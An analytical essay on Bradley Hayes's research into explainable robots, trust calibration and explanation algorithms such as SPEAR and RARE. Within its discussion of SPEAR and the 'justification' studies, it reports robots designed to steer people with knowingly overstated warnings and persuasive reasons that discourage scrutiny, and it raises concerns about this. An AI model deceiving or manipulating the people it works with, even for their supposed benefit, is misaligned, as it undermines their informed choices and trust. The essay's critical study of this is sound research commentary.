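# Bradley Hayes on transparency as a basis for safe and trustworthy robots

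## What Hayes argues

Bradley Hayes is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. He is an associate professor there and heads a research group called the Collaborative AI and Robotics Lab, or CAIRO. He studies human-robot collaboration, in which a person and a machine share a task and often a workbench. He earned his doctorate at Yale under the roboticist Brian Scassellati and then worked with Julie Shah at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the biography for his Boulder talk *Explainable AI for Achieving Shared Expectations During Human-Robot Collaboration*. He has also been chief technology officer of Circadence, a cybersecurity company, since October 2018, according to The Org's *Brad Hayes*.

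Hayes argues that people can work safely with autonomous machines, and rightly trust them, only if they can find out what the machines will do and why. This position combines several claims, and Hayes has stated it more strongly at some times than others.

### The terms, and a robot holding a bar

In his lecture slides *Explainable AI for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Hayes asks a robot holding a bar under what conditions it will drop the bar. The answer depends on the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A programmer may write the policy by hand, or the robot may learn it from data or by trial and error. A learned policy may consist of little more than numbers.

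The slides then show the kind of answer a robot could take directly from such a policy. The robot says it lets go whenever its situation falls in a certain "blue region of state space", and then lists columns of figures such as 12.4827 and 5.12893. (State space is the set of all situations the robot can tell apart, each described by a list of measurements.) The answer is accurate, but a person couldn't use it to know when to move their feet out of the way.

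Transparency is the degree to which people can find out what a system will do and why. Interpretability is narrower, covering the degree to which people can understand how a model works, from its design or by studying its insides. Explainable AI refers to methods that let a system give people an understandable account of its behaviour. A robot holding the bar might give the explanation "I let go when the bar is over the rack." It could produce that sentence even if nobody understood its insides, and then it matters a good deal whether the sentence is true of the robot's policy. Researchers call this faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the behaviour.

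The worker has a mental model of the robot, a working picture of how it behaves. If the worker expects the robot to let go only over the rack, and that is what it does, the two have shared expectations, Hayes's usual name for the goal of explanation. Suppose the robot also gives advice by calling out which way to step. A worker who follows a bad call into a stack of pallets has over-relied on the robot, and one who ignores a good call has under-relied on it. Trust calibration means avoiding both errors by matching trust to the robot's actual reliability.

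### From teamwork to explanation

Hayes and Shah (2017) state the argument concisely in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. They start from the view that teamwork depends on shared expectations and mutual understanding. These are hard to establish between a person and a robot because the two are unlikely to have a common language for intentions, plans or justifications.

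Hayes and Shah argue that letting co-workers read a robot's control code is not enough, for two reasons. A reader may get no meaningful insight from the code, particularly where statistical methods encode the policy. Even a reader who could understand it may not be able to find the behaviours relevant to the current job in reasonable time. The second objection applies more widely, because it covers even code that a programmer wrote by hand in plain conditional statements. A worker with one question might have to search ten thousand readable lines for the answer. People working around a robot with an interpretable controller can therefore still fail to understand its behaviour. Hayes and Shah conclude that the robot itself should be able to describe its policy and answer both general and specific questions about it, and they built a system that does so.

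In the slides, Hayes explains why this is a safety argument and not only one about convenience. A person working closely with a robot has to plan around what the robot is expected to do. If the worker expects the grip to hold and it opens, the bar lands on someone. Hayes therefore treats knowledge of a robot's policy and its failure modes (the particular ways it goes wrong) as central to managing risk. He also says a team needs to communicate when the partners have no prior knowledge of each other, when one has violated the other's expectations, and when they act jointly. This requires less communication than a running commentary, because partners who know each other's habits can do a good deal without speaking.

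The argument still has a gap. Teams may need shared expectations without needing explanations in words, and Hayes's own slides list several other ways to build those expectations. One is legible motion, where the robot moves so that an onlooker can tell early what it is reaching for. Another is cross-training, in which human and robot swap roles and learn each other's part. The best case for words is that they can cover situations that have not come up yet. For example, a worker can see from a legible reach that the robot is moving the bar to the rack, but not what would make it let go halfway.

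### Safety as the obstacle to deployment

In his talks, Hayes extends the same reasoning to explain why so few robots work among people. In *Achieving Safe Human-Robot Collaboration through Explainable AI*, a talk at Brown University, Hayes (2017) called the deployment of collaborative robots in human environments "largely infeasible" because it is difficult to make teammates that are helpful and safe. He suggested that transparent design and human-interpretable models could help robots operate safely. Hayes (2020) gave nearly the same explanation in *Explainable AI for Establishing Shared Expectations During Human-Robot Collaboration*, a talk at the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, but in the abstract he replaced "transparent design" with "explainability" and made shared expectations the main goal.

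The diagnosis is plausible, but Hayes claims only that explainability helps, and neither abstract offers evidence that poor explanation, rather than clumsy hands or unreliable perception, holds these robots back.

Hayes's view also assumes that there is somebody to explain things to. In *Using Natural Language in Human-Robot Collaboration with Brad Hayes*, an interview for the Robohub podcast, Nash (2019) and Hayes discussed why collaboration may sometimes be preferable to full autonomy, and how shared models and safety could allow wider adoption. A factory with no people on the floor has no co-workers whose expectations could be wrong, so the case for explanation is strongest where a human partner remains part of the work.

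### What the research on mental models adds

Hayes and two of his doctoral students reviewed the research behind shared expectations in *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020). They sort the field by who is modelling whom. In a first-order model, the robot estimates what the person believes and wants, usually by assuming that people act more or less rationally and working backwards from what they do. In a second-order model, the robot estimates how the person understands the robot. Explanation depends heavily on second-order models, because a robot that can tell what its partner has misunderstood can correct only that. Partners have a shared mental model when their understandings are compatible enough for them to expect the same things of the task.

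The survey gives the teamwork premise some support. Earlier studies of human teams found a correlation between members having similar mental models and the team performing better. Tabrez and colleagues single out more direct evidence from an experiment by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which a robot that revealed its capabilities and intent significantly improved the performance of the human-robot team.

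The survey's evidence on trust gives the thesis less support. Tabrez and colleagues report that people trust a collaborative robot when they can make out its role, have confidence in its abilities and accurately understand how it decides. But they also report, from earlier studies, that the robot's performance has the strongest influence on trust, so people may well come to trust a robot simply because it keeps working. They list transparency further down, with predictability and a low rate of faults.

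Trust is also difficult to measure. Most trust questionnaires in human-robot research were created for a single study, without the validation that is standard in the older field of human factors. One review that Tabrez and colleagues cite defines the trust measure as users' willingness to agree with the robot's decisions, so an explanation that persuaded people to follow bad advice would count as a success. Feelings about a robot can also differ from results. In work by Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal, a robot that anticipated its partner's actions made the collaboration feel more fluent without making it more efficient.

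The survey raises an ethical problem that Hayes's talk abstracts leave out. A robot that knows what a person believes can use that knowledge to steer them. Tabrez and colleagues give the example of an emergency evacuation, in which a robot might block a dangerous corridor with its body or say "fire in next hallway" and let people reroute themselves. They acknowledge that this is manipulation in the hope of some greater good, and they call for moral norms and for robots that justify their decisions when they break one. In the evacuation the statement is true and everyone benefits, but a false statement would work the same way and look the same from the outside. An account of when people *rightly* trust a robot has to separate explanations that inform from those that merely persuade. Shared expectations alone do not supply that distinction, because two partners can share an expectation that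 is wrong.

### Explanation or simulation

Hayes gave the simplest and most public version of the thesis in his 2019 TEDxMileHigh talk, *Can we trust artificial intelligence to make decisions for us?* According to the organisers' summary, he argued that we can trust AI only if we understand how and why it makes decisions. The examples were medical diagnosis, surgery and driving school buses. Read literally, the claim makes understanding a necessary condition of trust.

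A 2021 chapter by Hayes and Michael Moniz is harsher in tone but asks for less. They begin with the concern that as AI systems spread, people trust them implicitly, whether or not anyone has made sure that the systems behave as expected. Until we have explainable AI techniques or high-fidelity simulators to examine a model's logic in the situations where we intend to use it, they consider it "irresponsible to place our trust in" AI systems' ability to act for us.

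The chapter allows two routes to justified trust: explanation or a high-fidelity simulator. Such a simulator is a software copy of a system's surroundings, realistic enough that behaviour inside it is a fair guide to behaviour outside. An engineer can use one to put the robot through a hundred thousand carries and record every dropped bar, and may still have no idea why the drops happened. That engineer should not trust the robot on the TEDx version of the argument, but may on the chapter's version, at least for carries like the ones in the simulation. Pointing to a well-tested machine that nobody understands is therefore not enough to refute the chapter.

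Simulation is mostly a way for whoever decides on deployment to learn what a system will do. The worker holding the other end of the bar has not seen the simulation results and may have a question about today's bar. The 2017 argument still applies here, and combining the two papers gives a sensible division of labour, with testing before the robot arrives on the floor and explanation once it is there. How far testing can replace explanation is a question for research outside Hayes's lab.

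Both authors had a stake in the second route. The Org's *Michael J. Moniz* lists Moniz as founder and chief executive of Circadence, where Hayes is chief technology officer, and a biography of Hayes on the Talking Robotics seminar's site says he builds high-fidelity simulation and test environments there. The connection doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may help explain why the chapter covers cybersecurity alongside collaborative robots, and why it gives simulation as much weight as explanation when the talks on robotics hardly mention simulation.

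Hayes's later statements are milder than the earlier "only if". In the seminar talk, which draws on papers from as late as 2023, Hayes described communication as "often a requirement", given how opaque the decisions of autonomous systems are (*Bradley Hayes*). The newest joint work in Tabrez's *Publications* is a 2025 manuscript on policy elicitation, the survey's term for guiding people towards a better course of action, so the lab is still interested in steering people as well as informing them. A search found no statements by Hayes on large language models or on catastrophic risk from AI.

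### Three claims to test

Hayes's position can be tested only once it is broken into claims that could be false. Three of these claims matter most, and he has committed himself to some more firmly than others.

Hayes's most direct claim is that explanation exposes errors. Hayes and Shah say that their policy descriptions help non-experts diagnose faults. A fair test would compare how many faults people find in a faulty robot with and without explanations. The explanations must accurately describe the policy the robot follows, because describing a tidier one will hide the error the explanation was supposed to reveal.

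Hayes says outright that trust requires understanding. An argument about trust calibration also needs the claim that explanations lead people to accept good advice and reject bad advice, which he does not state explicitly in these talks and papers. It can fairly be inferred from his lab's research, which includes a 2022 workshop paper by Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes on using explanation to establish "appropriate reliance". But a study in which explanations raise trust whether the advice is good or bad would support the stated claim and count against the inferred one.

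The claim that explanation makes oversight safer needs the most inference. Hayes repeatedly asserts that explainability helps to ensure safe operation when a person and a robot work together. In oversight, by contrast, a person watches a system that acts largely on its own and steps in when it is about to go wrong. A 2020 workshop paper from the lab comes close to this subject by discussing how to tell drivers about an autonomous car's failure modes before the car hands over control. But a driver can understand why the car is failing and still take the wheel too late, so a test of the claim has to measure whether people intervene when they should, and in time.

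## Systems that describe their own behaviour

Hayes and Shah backed their 2017 argument with a working system. It produces policy explanations, which describe when a robot takes which actions in terms people understand. The system records what the robot does in each situation and summarises the results without reading the policy itself, so it can handle a neural network as well as hand-written code.

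### From a log to a sentence

A programmer annotates the robot's code, marking which functions count as actions and which variables describe the situation. The programmer also supplies communicable predicates, which are yes-or-no tests, each paired with a phrase such as "the part is within reach". The robot then runs as usual while the system logs each situation and the action taken in it. The system uses this log to build a model of the situations the robot met, what it did in them and what happened next.

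The system matches a person's question to one of three templates. For "When do you inspect the part?" it collects the states in which the robot inspected and looks for a description that fits those states and no others. For "What will you do when the belt is empty?" it finds the actions the robot took in that situation. For "Why didn't you inspect the part?" it compares the state the robot was in with the states in which the robot does inspect, and answers with the difference.

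To describe a group of states, the system applies every predicate to every state, which gives each state a row of true and false values. Joining the rows with "or" produces a correct description that is far too long to say aloud. Hayes and Shah shorten it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s for simplifying logical expressions. In their example, the robot acts when (C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2). If C1 means "the part is heavy" and C2 means "the gripper is full", the robot picks up both heavy and light parts, but only when the gripper isn't full. Weight makes no difference, so the expression reduces to "not C2". The template then turns this into the sentence "I pick up the part when the gripper is not full."

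Sometimes the available predicates can't pick out exactly the right states. A description may then include states in which the robot does not take the action (false positives) or leave out states in which it does (false negatives). These errors measure how far the description overstates or understates the behaviour, and they can have very different consequences. If a robot describes when it drops a bar, false positives make people keep their feet back more often than they need to, while false negatives leave them without warning in places where the bar falls.

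### Three small test cases

Hayes and Shah tried the system on three controllers. The first was a delivery agent on a four-by-four grid, which had learned by trial and error and stored its policy as a table. The system described it with 9 predicates after observing 250 actions. The second was a neural network that balanced a pole, for which they used 10 predicates. The third was an inspection robot running hand-coded rules, for which they used 6. The neural network is the most impressive case because it had no readable rules to look up.

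They compared the generated descriptions with ones written by experts. This is a reasonable way to check whether the descriptions include what a knowledgeable person would mention, but a weaker way to check whether they match the robot's actual policy, since an expert may describe the policy the robot was supposed to have.

The researchers also planted a fault for the inspection robot by placing parts out of its reach. A "why didn't you" question suits this fault because the condition that distinguishes the stalled robot from a working one has a name. Someone told that the part is not within reach knows what to move. The system can only report differences that a programmer named beforehand, so a greasy gripper would be harder to diagnose if nobody had written a predicate for grease.

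Hayes and Shah say that the method helps non-experts diagnose faults, but they report no test with users. The planted fault shows that the system can put useful information into words, but not that a worker would ask the right question or draw the right conclusion from the answer. The 2017 paper is best read as early work on small problems, and even its largest set of predicates is small.

### "No action" or no record

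In one of the paper's examples, someone asks the robot what it will do near a human, a question that bears directly on safety. If the system finds no matching state in its model, it answers that the robot performs no action.

A worker would probably take that as a promise to stop. But the model contains only what happened during logging. If the engineers recorded the robot overnight in an empty workshop, the search for states with a person nearby finds nothing, and the worker gets the same reassuring answer that a robot trained to freeze around people would give. The robot's actual policy may be to keep swinging the bar. Hand-written code has the same problem, because an emergency stop that never triggered during logging is missing from the model even if any programmer could find it in the source file.

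Many situations can go unobserved even in a toy problem. Nine yes-or-no predicates allow 512 combinations, so 250 observed actions cover fewer than half of them, though some combinations may be physically impossible. Rare situations on a factory floor are often the ones people most need to ask about.

Later versions of the method have the same problem. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the three question types to teams of agents. They call their model of the team's behaviour sound because every step in it matches at least one decision they sampled. The model therefore contains no invented behaviour, but it can still omit things the team does. The step that shortens the formula can hide this gap. Boggess and colleagues give the algorithm one list of states to include and another to exclude. The standard shortening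 method can treat a state on neither list as included or excluded, whichever makes the formula shorter, so the resulting sentence can cover a situation that never occurred.

One partial remedy that looks easy is for the system to count matching observations and report "I have no record of being near a human" when the count is zero. This would stop the worker from mistaking missing data for caution, though it would not reveal what the robot would do near a human.

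### Independent trials of the method

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, researchers at Ericsson and Swedish universities, later gave the 2017 method a harder test in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026). They ran it on four trained agents, three from public test problems and one that tilts the antennas of mobile-phone masts. They collected about 10,000 steps from each agent and reduced every measurement to "high" or "low". To measure faithfulness directly, they turned the explanations back into rules and checked how often the rules chose the same action as the agent.

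The method gave no explanation for two of the agents, one of which balanced a pole, as in Hayes and Shah's own case study. At least one action had occurred under every possible combination of high and low values, so the condition describing it always held and gave the listener no information. The coarse predicates were partly responsible. One high-or-low test for each of the problem's four measurements allows only 16 combinations, whereas Hayes and Shah used 10 predicates for their pole.

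For a simulated moon lander, the method produced rules with about 57 conditions, which matched the agent's action only 43% of the time. For the antenna agent, the rules had about 17 conditions and matched 72% of the time. When Terra and colleagues let rules from the 2017 method control the antennas, the average reward fell only from 0.554 to 0.527 per step. Rules can evidently perform nearly as well as the agent while differing from it on more than a quarter of its actions, so good performance does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

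Terra and colleagues were promoting a replacement that groups similar states and describes the common ones. It always returned an answer, but with the same high-or-low predicates it was no more faithful overall. It reached about 80% on the antennas once they allowed six levels for each measurement. They also used a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to interpret people's questions. They didn't use such models for the summarising, because the three they tried for turning the data into text dropped some of the information.

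The other obstacle is computation. According to Terra and colleagues, the work Quine-McCluskey requires grows as 3ⁿ/n, where n is the number of predicates, so going from 10 predicates to 20 multiplies it by nearly 30,000. Teams make the problem worse because each agent adds its own predicates. In a rescue example from Boggess and colleagues, the unmodified 2017 method also included irrelevant facts about a fire and an obstacle in its answer about saving a victim, and it omitted that a drone needs a ground robot's help. Boggess and colleagues used knowledge of the task to filter out irrelevant agents and predicates, which let them generate explanations for teams of up to 19 agents. In their user study, the explanations significantly improved people's answers to questions about what the agents would do. This is better evidence of understanding than anything in the 2017 paper, but it comes from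 a modified method and doesn't show that people can find faults.

### A cheaper search

Hayes's lab developed an algorithm called SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Elicitation for Augmenting Rewards) to reduce the computation the search requires. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) give the fullest account in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*. They replace the exponential search with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each variable is 1 if a predicate is included in the message and 0 if it is left out.

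Every predicate has a cost, such as the length of its phrase, and the program looks for the cheapest set that covers all the target states. Tabrez and colleagues write the problem as

minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ, subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every target state i.

The variable xⱼ represents the choice to include predicate j, and cⱼ is its cost. uᵢⱼ is 1 if the predicate is true in target state i, so the constraint requires at least one chosen predicate to cover each target. vₖⱼ is 1 if the predicate also covers step k of the route the listener should take. L is a large penalty for that overlap, which makes the program less likely to warn people away from the safe route. When no exact description exists, Quine-McCluskey fails, but SPEAR can produce an approximate one.

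In its simpler cases, SPEAR found a description in under 50 seconds with nearly 10,000 predicates. Tabrez and colleagues say the 2017 method takes 60 to 120 seconds with 10 predicates on similar hardware. The improvement is real, but the two predicate counts may not be comparable. SPEAR treats combinations such as "in the central hallway and holding a fire extinguisher" as separate predicates, and 14 basic tests can yield more than 16,000 combinations. If the 10,000 includes combinations, a running time proportional to that count could still grow exponentially with the number of basic tests.

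A person may still have to write those basic tests by hand for each new setting. Tabrez and colleagues suggest that large language models could help, although they consider such models too weak at planning and too poorly grounded in the real world to give reliable explanations in high-stakes situations. They cite work from 2021 and 2023 for that judgement.

### Warning a driver

The lab had already proposed the integer-programming approach for warning drivers of automated cars, where seconds matter. Some of these cars let the driver look away from the road but require them to take over on request. The request is usually a generic alarm, so the driver has to work out what has gone wrong. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling*, wanted the warning to identify the danger.

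Their method simulates many possible continuations of the drive and groups together states with similar expected rewards, where a low reward means a bad outcome. If a group is both likely and bad, the system treats it as a failure mode and looks for the shortest set of predicates that describes it. The warning depends on the simulation, so a hazard missing from the car's model of the road produces no group or label, much as a person missing from the 2017 log produces no matching state.

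Tabrez and colleagues proposed two driving-simulator studies. One would compare a generic alert with a full sentence and with messages naming the hazard, its direction or both. They expected naming both to work best, and the full sentence to do worse because it would take too long to hear. The other would compare the complete system with an ordinary alarm. Both would measure how often drivers avoided a failure such as a crash, so they could test the claim about safer oversight. The paper reports no results, and Tabrez's publication list shows no later driving study.

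### Explanations that change what people do

Hayes and Shah's 2017 system was meant to let a robot describe its own policy, whereas SPEAR is meant to change people's policies by giving them information about the world. It estimates from someone's behaviour which outcomes they expect to be good or bad, then simulates where those beliefs would lead them. If someone is heading for a fire they don't know about, it searches for a phrase that will make them change course.

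The phrase need not be accurate. In one example from Tabrez and colleagues, the system announces that the centre hallway is on fire when only parts of it are burning. The extra locations are false positives under the 2017 measure, but the designers accept them here because the listener still takes a safe route. The evacuation example in the lab's 2020 survey also used a warning to steer people, but that warning was true. Someone who needed to fetch a colleague from the hallway would be worse off for believing this one.

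In simulated evacuations, software agents standing in for people earned substantially higher rewards when they received messages from SPEAR. In a demonstration with real robots, one robot detected another reaching for an energy drink that wasn't rubbish and told it that throwing the drink away was bad, and the second robot changed its plan. In both tests, the listeners updated their beliefs exactly as the algorithm assumes, which people may not do.

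Tabrez and colleagues went on to test three kinds of message with people: raw coordinates, exact descriptions in the 2017 style, and shorter, looser descriptions. Twelve graduate researchers in AI and robotics ranked them across five tasks, and nine said they would choose the loose descriptions for further tasks. The participants tended to rank the coordinates above the exact descriptions on two simple navigation puzzles, but the exact descriptions did better in the more complex rescue and cleaning tasks. The participants had already seen the best course of action when they ranked the messages, so the study measured their preferences and not whether the messages would have helped them.

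A second study did measure decisions. It split 38 people recruited online into two equal groups. One received step-by-step plans and the other received descriptions of what was good or bad in the situation, such as "There are bad rewards in the purple and orange cells." After the advice, people given plans made 4.74 correct choices out of 5 on average and those given descriptions made 4.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people given descriptions had accurate knowledge of the situation in 4.11 tasks on average, against 1.82 for those given plans. They also rated their trust in the system higher, at 5.83 on a seven-point scale against 4.66.

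This supports Hayes's view that an explanation can teach people something that a bare instruction doesn't. However, better understanding didn't lead to better choices, perhaps because most people in both groups were already choosing correctly. It might have helped if some of the advice had been wrong, but experts had checked the plans for correctness, so nobody in the plan group had bad advice to reject. One participant in that group reported following the directions closely and ignoring their own first choice, which would have been over-reliance if the plan had been bad.

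## Experiments with people

The lab's experiments began in 2019 with a puzzle in which a robot warned people about their mistakes. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 26 people at a university to play a version of sudoku with coloured blocks, across a table from a robot arm called Sawyer. The board had six rows of six cells. Each row needed one block of each colour, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally. The player and the robot each filled the three rows nearest to them, and a careless early choice could leave no legal move where their rows met in the middle.

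### Working out what the player has missed

The coaching method, called RARE (Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation), assumes that a player who makes a mistake is reasoning well from incomplete knowledge of the game. In a simple example from Tabrez and colleagues, someone walks to a corner worth 10 points although another corner is worth 100, probably because they don't know about the 100-point corner.

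For the sudoku, the researchers split knowledge of the game into three parts: the row rule, the touching rule and the reward for winning. A player may know or not know each part, which allows eight combinations. The robot works out how someone with each combination would play and checks which one best fits the moves so far. It then simulates the rest of the game for a player with that knowledge. If the player fails in the simulation, the robot tries adding each missing part and gives the one that improves the result most as its reason.

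The number of combinations doubles with each added part, and Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that this quickly makes the method unworkable for complicated tasks. The method also checks only for missing knowledge, so it can't detect when a player believes in a rule that doesn't exist.

Players had to set each block aside and do a multiplication problem before placing it, which gave the robot time to interrupt. It told ten players only that their move would make the game fail, and gave another ten the same warning plus the rule they would end up breaking. The other six made no mistake that called for a warning.

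Eight of the ten players who were warned without being given a reason went on to make the game unsolvable, compared with two of the ten who heard a reason. The lab quotes these results as 80% and 20%. The researchers hadn't expected the difference; they had thought that unexplained warnings might only slow people down. They reported no significance test for the difference, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split.

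The players' comments suggest why it happened. One who heard no reason wrote, "I did not believe it as it did not give details". Of the two who failed despite hearing a reason, one was too absorbed to take in what the robot said, and the other had started to see it as a competitor.

This is good evidence that reasons can reduce under-reliance, at least in one puzzle with a small group of young people from technical fields. The experiment could not show whether reasons affect over-reliance, because the robot had learned every solution to the board in advance, so its warnings were always right and players did best by obeying them. One player recalled the robot explaining why a move was wrong "even though it was the right move", and said the reasons made the robot easy to trust. The remark is ambiguous, but the player may have given way without being convinced.

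### Arrows, heatmaps and an unreliable drone

In 2022 the lab paired people with a less reliable partner, a simulated drone with a mine detector. Nineteen people wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay images on the wearer's view of the room, and played a life-size version of the computer game Minesweeper. They walked around a grid of 45 virtual boxes looking for four mines while the drone flew over the boxes. Luebbers (2024) gives the full results in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, a doctoral thesis that Hayes supervised.

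The detector raised a false alarm on 10% of empty boxes and missed 1% of mines. One pass over all 45 boxes would produce about four false alarms and four real ones. The drone used an algorithm called MARS (Min-entropy Algorithm for Robot-supplied Suggestions) to combine its readings into a probability for each box, and kept revising its advice.

Each person played three rounds. In one, arrows on the floor showed where to go next. In another, a heatmap coloured each box by its chance of hiding a mine, with no suggested route. The last round combined the two. People ranked the combination above arrows alone for trust and for interpretability, and 11 of the 19 said they would choose it for another round. The researchers had expected people to find the heatmap alone the most stressful display. People tended to rate arrows alone as the most demanding, but no difference between any two displays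 in these ratings was statistically significant.

People finished fastest with the combination, in 237 seconds on average, compared with 253 with arrows and 297 with the heatmap. Only the difference between the combination and the heatmap was significant. People always used the combination last, because they needed to have seen both displays first, so practice may explain some of its advantage in speed and perhaps in the rankings.

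The evidence on independence is weaker than later summaries suggest. The lab measured independence with the compliance rate, the share of a person's moves that match the robot's recommendations. The rate was 83% with arrows and 78% with the combination, not a significant difference. Many departures came from people opening boxes out of caution, and when Luebbers excluded those moves, the rates were 90% and 83%, just short of significance (p = 0.056). Yet the University of Colorado Boulder's *PhD students explore trust between humans and robots with augmented reality version* reported that people followed the advice when it made sense to them and acted for themselves when it didn't. Some participants described playing that way, but the compliance figures don't establish it.

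In *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* (2022), Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes report that some participants assumed the arrows were inherently correct, while others often ignored them. This difference depended heavily on participants' earlier experience with AI and robots. When the heatmap was added, their trust tended to be between these extremes.

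Even this study, with its error-prone detector, leaves open whether the heatmap helped people spot a bad recommendation. Their moderate trust looks calibrated, since they could see where the drone was unsure, but the compliance rates don't separate good advice from bad. Someone who followed half of each would also show moderate trust, and it would be badly placed.

### When an explanation is worth the interruption

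Players of the Minesweeper game disliked it when the arrows suddenly changed direction, and many wanted to know why. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) addresses that complaint. It uses the word "justification" for an explanation that a robot gives when its advice differs from what the person expects, "with the intent of convincing or influencing a human agent". Constant explanations would tire people and teach them to stop paying attention, so the robot has to choose when to explain.

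Their rule compares the value of closing the gap in expectations with the cost of interrupting. It measures the gap in two ways. D is the difference between the reward the robot expects if the person follows its new advice and the reward the person expects from their own plan. T is the difference between the two routes. It counts every square that lies on only one of them, and gives nearby squares more weight. The value of a justification is

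V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT),

where the Greek letters are weights that the designers tune. The robot explains itself when V is greater than C, the cost of the interruption.

In an invented example, a searcher is walking west on a drone's earlier advice and expects to find two treasures. New readings lead the drone to recommend going east, where it predicts three, so D is 1. Each route has two squares that the other lacks, one of them a step away and the other two steps away. If a square counts as 0.5 at one step and 0.25 at two, the four squares give a T of 1.5. With α and β set to 1 and the other weights to 0.5, V is 1.5, the largest of 1, 1.5 and 1.25. This exceeds an interruption penalty of 1.2, so the drone should interrupt. If the routes differed only in a couple of distant squares and had nearly the same expected reward, V would be close to zero and the drone would not interrupt.

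The robot can't observe what the person expects, so it assumes that they still believe the last advice they received. That assumption fails when a searcher has spotted something for themselves. The rule also doesn't depend on whether the new advice is good, so a faulty reading that sharply changes the route will trigger a justification just as a real discovery would.

To check the timing of justifications, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of a treasure hunt to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The students rated from 1 to 5 how useful a justification would be at each point where one could appear.

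| When the drones explained | Justifications in 21 turns | Mean usefulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
| When the rule called for it | 5 | 4.16 |

The last two schedules offered the same number of justifications, so the large gap between them comes from better timing. However, the raters were experts who judged usefulness while watching someone else play, and they made no decisions themselves.

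### The reasons that persuaded people

The main experiment kept the timing rule and varied what the drones told people. Luebbers and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the games of 91 of them. Each played two rounds, with 60 turns to find 25 treasures buried in a maze. Drones searched the maze at the same time and drew a route that the player could follow or ignore. Players earned a small bonus for each treasure they found.

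When the advice changed enough to trigger the rule, 36 players received a reason based on outcomes. This was a single sentence comparing the old and new routes, either by how many treasures each would yield overall or by how many moves each would take to reach the next treasure. Another 36 received a reason based on evidence, which was a map showing how the chances of finding treasure had changed. Some of them saw the whole map, and others saw only the two places being compared. The remaining 19 players saw the new route with no reason.

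| Average result | Outcome-based reasons | Evidence-based reasons | No reasons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compliance, all turns | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Compliance, turns that triggered the rule | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Perceived intelligence, out of 7 | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 |

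Players given outcome-based reasons followed the drones significantly more than either other group and found significantly more treasure. The drones' advice was good, so players who followed it more tended to find more treasure (a correlation of 0.77). Evidence-based reasons did not significantly improve either measure compared with giving no reasons.

The groups ranked differently in the questionnaires, which had 80 usable responses. Players rated drones that showed their evidence as more trustworthy and more intelligent than drones that quoted outcomes, and they found the evidence easier to interpret and more informative. But players who saw this evidence, the probabilities behind a changing line on a map, did not trust the drones significantly more than players who saw only the line and were given no reasons. This result fits poorly with the claim that trust depends on understanding.

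If trust means willingness to follow advice, outcome-based reasons built the most trust. But the group given those reasons scored lowest of the three on the questionnaire, though not significantly lower than the group given no reasons.

On the turns that triggered the rule, people complied more often when given outcome-based reasons than evidence-based ones, but the seven-point lead of outcome-based reasons over no reasons was not significant. Over the whole game that lead was nearly thirteen points, so it must have been even larger on the turns when nobody saw a reason. The reasons may have worked more by making people willing to follow the drones in general than by persuading them to accept a particular change of route.

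### Persuasion and calibration

An outcome-based reason gives a forecast without explaining what it is based on. A player who reads that the new path will yield four treasures and the old one three can't tell whether the drone has a strong reading or a faulty sensor. Luebbers and colleagues observe that such reasons leave "little room to think critically about or question" their accuracy, and think this is partly why they work. These reasons were the least transparent in the study and the most persuasive. The researchers recommend them when the robot is likely to be more competent than the person, or when time is short.

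In a 2022 workshop paper, *Mediating Trust and Influence in Human-Robot Interaction via Explainable AI*, Tabrez and Hayes describe their aim as agents capable of "manipulating and adapting their teammates' behavior". They are contrasting their work with research on robots that adapt to people. They also propose explanations that would help users judge the quality of advice, an aim that conflicts with the first when the advice is wrong.

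Luebbers and colleagues warn that if the drones had been incompetent, players would probably have relied too much on their poor guidance and done significantly worse. In *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, Luebbers and Hayes (2024) likewise note that following the advice and doing well went together in this game but won't in every setting.

Their remedy is to match the type of reason to the robot's confidence. In a prototype for augmented-reality headsets, a drone gives the short forecast when its confidence is high and shows its map of probabilities when its confidence is low, so that the person will stop and think. This is a sensible use of people's limited attention, but it depends on the robot's confidence being low when its advice is likely to be wrong. A drone with a faulty sensor and high confidence would give the persuasive forecast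 when the person most needed to see the evidence.

The experiment couldn't test this remedy because the drones were competent in every group, so it doesn't show how people respond to a bad adviser. Players who saw evidence took longer over their moves, which Luebbers and colleagues read as a sign of more deliberate thinking. It may be, but the map alternated between old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds, so players may have spent some of the extra time watching it change. Taking longer also doesn't make players better calibrated if they then reject good advice.

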